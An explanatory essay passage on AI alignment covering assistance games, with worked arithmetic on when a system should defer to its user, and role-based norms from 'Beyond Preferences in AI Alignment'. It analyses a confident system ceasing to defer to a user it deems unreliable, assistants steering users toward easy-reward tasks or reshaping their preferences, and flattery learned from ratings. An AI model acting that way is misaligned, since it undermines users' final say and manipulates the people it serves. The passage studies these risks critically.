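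*Assistance games*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, go further by making the person a player in the game. The person and the system both act to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The system learns about the reward from what the person does, and it has a reason to ask questions or let the person stop it.

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the system acts without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. Asking is better if the user always knows the right answer, because the user then allows the action only when it is good, which raises the expected value to 6.

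Now suppose that the user gives the wrong answer with probability e. Good actions go ahead less often and some bad ones get through, so the expected value of asking is

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

If e is 0.4, asking is worth 2, the same as acting. If the system becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should ask only if the user is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this example, asking is better than acting only when the user is less likely to be wrong than the system.

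Human irrationality also matters here, because a system that is confident and considers its user unreliable has a reason to stop deferring to them. A system that overestimates people's rationality, as GPT-4o did, would defer to some mistakes it should question. Whether a system should stop deferring depends on whether its estimate of the user's errors is right, and that estimate again rests on normative assumptions. People may also want the final say even when they are more likely than the system to be wrong, but the calculation leaves this out because it counts only the results of the action.

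### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should follow norms that suit their role, as doctors and accountants do, instead of targeting a person's preferences. People hire an accountant without first explaining all their values, and they expect the accountant not to help them cheat on their taxes.

The paper accepts that maximising a reward can be appropriate when the system's scope is limited. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they will usually weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, so a single number can represent what they want. A badly chosen reward will also do limited damage if the system has limited reach. This agrees with the part of the claim that has held up best so far, which concerns narrow tasks.

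A general assistant that works for someone over many years poses a harder problem. Developers might give it a different reward for each context, such as writing emails or planning meals. But if the assistant maximises its total reward across contexts, it has an incentive to steer the user towards the ones where reward is easy to get. It might persuade the user to ask for simple recipes instead of help with a difficult report. The paper calls this a context manipulation incentive. One suggested remedy is an assistant that has preferences within each context but none about which context it is in, though according to the paper it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

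People's preferences also change, sometimes without becoming better informed. An assistant that serves only whatever preferences the user has at the time may have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. To avoid this, developers would need to say which changes are legitimate.

In the paper's account, a good assistant knows that it may be wrong about what the user values. When someone faces a hard choice between careers, it helps them understand the options and doesn't pretend to know the best answer. It can put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and it considers other people's interests. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because developers supply the norms and the system needn't infer them from the user's behaviour.

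Such norms also give clearer guidance about hypocrisy. An assistant that served the preferences of the student with the coin would help her get the better task and look fair. An assistant with norms about honesty and other people's interests would refuse to misreport the toss, without needing to know whether she sincerely wanted to be fair. The norms are less helpful for the gym member, since the assistant would still need a good estimate of how often she will go.

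According to the paper, human ratings already work somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and may not be saying what they would want for themselves. Their ratings teach a model an approximate standard for assistants. But a standard learned from ratings can still have the same faults, such as flattery and errors that raters don't notice, because interpreting the ratings differently doesn't make the raters better informed.

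People also have to agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, and expect these to differ between systems. Agreement seems realistic for an accounting assistant, because accountants already have professional rules. For a news feed, readers may want an editor who respects their interests, publishers one who sends them visitors, and people in the news one who leaves them alone. Developers would have to choose between these standards or find a compromise before training the system.
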